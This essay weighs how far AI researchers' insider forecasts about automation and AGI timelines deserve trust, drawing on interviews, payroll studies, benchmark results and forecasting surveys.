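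Employment figures measure what Patel was estimating, but they change slowly and for many reasons. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, an August 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used records from the large US payroll company ADP. It found that among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations since late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown.

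"Exposed" means that AI could in principle do or speed up much of the work, not that employers use it that way. The 13% is also a relative decline in one age group, so it isn't comparable to Patel's 25% of all white-collar employment. The difference between age groups fits his argument, since older employees know more about their firms and beginners do more of the standard tasks that a model can learn from public examples. But the decline may instead have happened because companies that overhired during the pandemic stopped recruiting beginners, and the paper's adjustment for events at individual firms can't rule out every explanation of this kind.

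The study's data also end in mid-2025, before most of the improvement on the Remote Labor Index, so they can't show any effect on payrolls from agents that complete 41.3% of freelance projects.

### Why progress can't settle the question

None of these measurements tests what Douglas and Bricken said about a stall, because progress didn't stall. Between May 2025 and November 2026, labs improved their algorithms, used more computing power, trained new base models and bought far more office tasks. The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% reflects all of these changes, along with better software around the models. It therefore doesn't show whether existing methods plus data would have produced most of the gain, as Douglas would expect, or very little of it, as Patel would.

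Patel's estimate was for a world in which AI progress had stopped, so it wouldn't be refuted if white-collar employment fell by half before 2030. He expected continual learning to arrive eventually and to have enormous effects. A small fall wouldn't refute Douglas either if labs had spent their money on coding and mathematics instead of collecting data for other jobs.

A lab could test the claim by recreating the stall for one occupation, such as payroll work. It would take an open model from early 2025 and train it on as much new payroll data as it could buy, using only the methods known then. It would then try the model at employers whose records weren't used in training, and count how many hours of payroll work their staff still had to do. If one round of training worked at nearly all of them, Douglas's arithmetic would hold for that occupation. If each employer needed its own round, the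 lab would also learn the cost of a round, the number on which his argument most depends.

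## How much weight the researchers' inside view deserves

Douglas and Bricken had no such test to cite in May 2025, so they often relied on what they had seen at work. They and the other speakers appealed to four kinds of inside knowledge: a company's unpublished results, how much effort it has put into something, what its researchers once planned, and daily use of the models. Some of these deserve much more trust than others.

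### Unpublished results

When Patel suggested that models were bad at deep conceptual work, Bricken brought up the interpretability agent, whose skill he said had been "a surprise to people, even internally". Employees see such results first and know what their colleagues had expected. But if people who worked with Claude every day were surprised, they had misjudged it, which is a reason to rate the model higher and trust their forecasts slightly less.

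Listeners also hear only about the results a guest chooses to mention, while employees know about the failures too. If a team tries 20 new uses for a model and one works very well, a guest can describe that one truthfully and still give a false impression of the model. In a video announcing GPT-5, Dubois had the model build an app for learning French, and it worked. According to The Transcript Desk, he later said that the demonstration had failed in the last rehearsal, which viewers did not see.

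A single result mostly shows what the current model can do with the right tools. It is evidence about general ability only if nobody trained the model for that task, as with the interpretability agent. Outsiders can check the result once the company publishes its method or releases the model.

Bricken's other example was a drug that a friend's organisation, Future House, had discovered with the help of language models and was about to announce. When Patel asked how, Bricken said he knew of it only from a conversation. His impression was that the model had read the literature and proposed experiments, which people then carried out. He had heard the news early but had no special knowledge of how much the model had contributed.

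### Knowledge of effort

Slow progress on a task can mean that the method works badly or that few people have tried. Outsiders see only the scores, but an employee knows roughly how many colleagues work on each task. Douglas used this knowledge to explain why computer use lagged. He said that no lab had a thousand people perfecting it, and that every part of building a model was a "best effort" under great time pressure.

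The researchers' inside knowledge is more useful for predicting the next model than for judging general ability. A neglected skill should improve quickly once a lab assigns people to it, but a general model wouldn't need a team for every skill.

The labs' choice of what to work on can also become an excuse for a missed forecast, as Douglas recognised. He told Patel he would be "extremely surprised" if there were no reasonably robust computer-use agents by May 2026, and that in that case he would expect progress to take longer. But he allowed himself an "escape patch". If coding had pulled far ahead, he might conclude that everyone had kept working on coding, though he didn't expect this. Stating the exception in advance was fairer than inventing it afterwards, but outsiders would still have needed the labs' staffing figures to know whether it applied.

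People without inside knowledge predicted much of AI's progress on simple computer tasks in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the best score on OSWorld, a benchmark of such tasks, rose from 24.5% to 72.6% that year. The median forecast of 421 people who answered a public survey was 60%.

### Memory of past roadmaps

McGrew backed his claim that the path was obvious inside OpenAI in 2020 with specific memories. He told Sequoia Capital that OpenAI started teaching GPT-3 to code in January 2020, as soon as researchers saw what the model could do. When Anthropic released a model that could use a computer, friends asked him whether he had seen it coming. He answered that he and his former colleagues had worked on the idea together before some of them left to found Anthropic. One person from that project went to Anthropic, and another developed Operator,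 OpenAI's computer-using agent.

McGrew is a good witness to what his team planned, but people remember successful plans better than failed ones. An outsider would need to see all of OpenAI's bets from 2020, including the failures, to judge how well it foresaw the next five years. OpenAI could settle this by publishing its planning documents from that year.

Of the four kinds of appeal, this one is the most directly relevant to general ability, because McGrew uses it to argue that AGI needs no new fundamental idea. It also has to support the longest forecast, which runs to 2035.

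He also said that people outside the leading labs probably no longer see the new ideas in reasoning. Academic papers had started to look to him like rediscoveries of things OpenAI had found long before. But he had left OpenAI, so by this argument his own view of the newest ideas was becoming less reliable. Buck Shlegeris, in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, doubts that the labs have many important technical secrets, because models whose weights anyone can download aren't far behind the best closed ones, despite less computing power and worse data. He adds that developers probably trained many of these models on the closed models' answers, which makes the labs' technical lead look smaller than it is.

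### Daily use

Bricken thought people no longer needed to speculate about what agents could do. He advised sceptics to try Claude Code and was surprised by how many critics hadn't used the models recently or at all. Anyone with a subscription can follow this advice, so it requires the least trust of the four.

But people at AI companies mostly use the models for programming, which is what the models do best. An older online comment, *Of course AI company employees have the most hands-on experience*, says that the benefits were reaching programmers but few other people. The commenter largely accepts the case for an intelligence explosion but was still getting almost no use out of AI. Even Douglas was still filling in his own visa forms in May 2025, though he kept thinking that models would take this over within a year. Patel became more sceptical about using the models for office work after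 spending over a hundred hours with them.

Daily use is also a poor guide to the speed of progress. Dubois said that from around December 2025, he and his colleagues at OpenAI could trust models with a significant part of their work. He thinks the models had been improving steadily, but users experience a sudden jump because a tool becomes useful only once it is reliable enough. Someone who judged the pace of progress by that month alone would greatly overestimate it.

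### How far ahead employees can see

Shlegeris, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, has tried to estimate the size of the inside advantage. He imagines choosing between a job at a leading AI company and a crystal ball that shows him what he will know a certain number of months from now. His median guess is that the two would be equally useful if the crystal ball looked 2.5 months ahead. The company employees he asked typically gave a similar answer.

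If Shlegeris is roughly right, inside information covers about a tenth of Douglas's two-year forecast and a twenty-fifth of his five-year one. For the rest, Douglas has to rely on judgement, as outsiders do. The estimate needs some adjustment, though, because Shlegeris was asking about information that helps make AI safe. He also talks to lab employees all the time, so their lead over most outsiders is longer than their lead over him.

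The lead has sometimes been longer for specific discoveries. OpenAI finished pre-training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept o1 secret for about ten. Anthropic and OpenAI also knew the best balance between a model's size and its training data before Google DeepMind published it. But employees know little about what other companies are doing. Shlegeris says most people, including employees of American AI companies, seem not to have expected DeepSeek's V3 to be so good. Sutskever runs an AI company, yet he cited "what people say on Twitter" for his claim that companies now use more computing power for RL than for pre-training.

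One of Shlegeris's examples counts against the case for RL. His impression, for which he gives no evidence, is that OpenAI's staff knew well before outsiders that scaling up RL on tasks with many steps wouldn't be enough for massive gains in ability. If he is right, an outsider who assumed that the labs' private information must point to fast progress would have been wrong about the method Douglas was scaling.

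### Reasons to discount what they say

People who expect AGI soon are more likely to take jobs building it. Even if everyone had the same information, opinion inside a lab would therefore differ from opinion outside:

odds inside the lab = odds among equally informed people × (share of believers who join / share of doubters who join)

Suppose informed people are evenly split on whether AGI will arrive within five years, and 8% of the believers but only 2% of the doubters join an AI lab. Then 80% of lab staff will expect AGI within five years, even though the evidence has convinced only half of informed people.

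AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* looked for this bias in an old collection of published predictions. The median researcher working on AGI expected human-level AI about two decades earlier than the median AI researcher in other areas. AI Impacts treats that gap as a rough upper limit on the bias, because the AGI researchers may also have known more. It also thinks people who stay out of the field are probably somewhat too pessimistic.

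The speakers' financial interests are a more obvious reason for doubt. When Bricken encouraged listeners to apply for jobs at Anthropic or at Goodfire, a company Anthropic had invested in, Patel joked that Bricken would do anything to raise the value of his equity. But not everything the speakers said would help their employers. Douglas warned that without the right policies, automation could leave the world "fundamentally worse". He wanted governments to stop people who owned shares or land before AGI from becoming far richer than everyone else, and he is presumably one of those people. He also advised countries to invest heavily in data centres, which would benefit his industry.

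Agreement among colleagues is weaker evidence than it looks, because they read the same internal documents and argue over lunch. If the errors of any two of n equally reliable people have a correlation of ρ, their average forecast is worth as much as that of this many independent people:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the errors in colleagues' forecasts have a correlation of 0.5, 20 colleagues provide about as much evidence as two independent forecasters. Bricken mentioned "active debate" inside Anthropic over what models can and can't do, which should reduce the correlation for questions about current models. It may not reduce it for the assumption that more RL will keep working. Sutskever thinks scaling has "sucked out all the air in the room", so that every company does much the same thing. If so, agreement between companies is also weaker evidence.

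Some evidence that could answer these doubts is confidential. Douglas wouldn't tell Patel how labs divide their money between computing power and people's time, saying, "I can't really talk about where exactly people sit on that scaffold." How they divide it largely determines how much it would cost to automate office work one task at a time. Douglas may have had excellent evidence, but listeners couldn't take it into account.

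A friendly host might let weak claims pass. Patel introduced Douglas and Bricken as his good friends, but he still told them "You're evading my question" when they wouldn't give him a direct answer about his taxes. McGrew's hosts at Sequoia Capital, which invests in technology companies, challenged him less, and neither asked what would change his mind. When he said that no fundamental idea would be missing even in 2035, one host called it a "hot take", said she was glad to have it on the record, and asked about the history of reasoning.

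### Recorded forecasts

A dated forecast lets outsiders judge a speaker without seeing the private evidence, and it puts the speaker's reputation at stake. At the start of the May 2025 interview, Patel regretted not having recorded predictions the year before, and Bricken replied, "Hold us accountable." Douglas then made his forecast about software engineers, which came true early by METR's measure. This counts in his favour, but the forecast was about the next year of coding, which someone in his position should know most about.

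The survey that Epoch AI analysed shows how hard it is to draw conclusions about AGI from successes like this:

| Question | When people made their forecasts | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |
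| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, which raised the starting score to 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath. The revenue forecasters also started from an outdated figure, but Epoch AI estimates that their forecasts would still have been much too low with a newer one.

Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than the others but were no more accurate overall. People with very different views about AGI can therefore be equally good at predicting next year's scores. Most respondents weren't lab employees, but the same caution applies to Douglas. His success with software makes him more credible about the next model, but it adds much less credibility to his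 five-year forecast.

Two other studies compare people inside the industry with people outside it. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) surveyed employees of AI companies, academic economists, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030, but only a small fall in the share of people working or looking for work, about what an ageing population would cause anyway. The median forecast for economic growth in every group was 2.5% a year, compared with the 2.0% that official and private forecasters typically expect in the medium run.

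Judging by the median, the typical employee of an AI company doesn't seem to expect rapid upheaval in the job market. A minority may still agree with Douglas, and a drop-in worker could exist for some time before it affected the whole economy. But anyone who trusts Douglas because he works in the industry has the same reason to give some weight to these colleagues' views.

The second study is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals didn't differ systematically in their beliefs. The median expert expected much less progress than the leaders of the top AI companies did. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own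 uncertainty for the other half.

The experts aren't necessarily right. Epoch AI thinks respondents to the public survey were probably more optimistic about near-term progress than almost anyone else, yet they expected only about half the revenue the AI companies reached.

### Insiders who disagree

McGrew recalled that Sutskever was in the room at OpenAI in 2020 when the roadmap seemed obvious. Five years later, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Sutskever told Patel that another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but wouldn't transform everything. He thought current methods would "go some distance and then peter out". According to The Decoder, he later clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements, but "something important" would still be missing.

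Sutskever illustrated the problem with two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for only 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career, and Sutskever said models were like the first, only more so. He also suspects that companies choose RL tasks with public tests in mind. Combined with poor generalization, this could explain why a model that does very well on difficult tests can fix one bug, introduce a second, and then bring back the first when asked to fix the second.

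Sutskever expects it to take 5 to 20 years, until sometime between 2030 and 2045, to build a system that learns as well as a person. The earliest date matches the end of Douglas's five-year timeline. Sutskever also thinks AI companies could earn "stupendous revenue" even if their present approach stalls. His view is therefore compatible with a great deal of automation before anyone builds a humanlike learner, but not with McGrew's claim that the fundamental ideas are complete.

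Sutskever's dissent should be discounted as much as the others' optimism. His company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion, most recently at a valuation of $32 billion, and its main selling point is a different technical approach. He argued that testing a new idea doesn't require the largest amount of computing power, since the transformer's inventors used no more than 64 chips for any one experiment. When Patel pointed out that OpenAI reportedly spends more on experiments in a year than Safe Superintelligence has raised in total, Sutskever replied that bigger companies have to divide their computing power among more kinds of work. Both arguments are reasonable, but they are also convenient for a smaller company. He said he had many opinions about what makes people learn so well but couldn't discuss them freely, so outsiders can't check his private reasons any more than they can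 check Douglas's.

Leaving a lab doesn't change every researcher's views in the same way. McGrew left OpenAI and still thinks it had found the essential ideas. Tworek left and now considers continuous learning central to AGI, though he may have thought so before and only become freer to say it. Schulman was still at OpenAI when he told Patel that training on long tasks might leave other deficits, so researchers can express doubts without leaving.

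Opinion inside a lab can also change within weeks. Dubois said that when a new model looks good early in training, everyone at OpenAI gets very excited. Then people notice where it does badly and start to underrate it. How they feel at release depends largely on where they are in this cycle. The swings were larger than usual for GPT-5.5.

When Douglas and Bricken spoke to Patel in May 2025, Douglas described some of Claude 4's features as still "coming up". The approaching release may have affected their mood, but listeners can't tell whether it made them more hopeful or less. Interviewing the same people at several points in the release cycle would help. Patel interviewed them twice, 14 months apart. Douglas was optimistic both times, although he changed his explanation of what was holding agents back.
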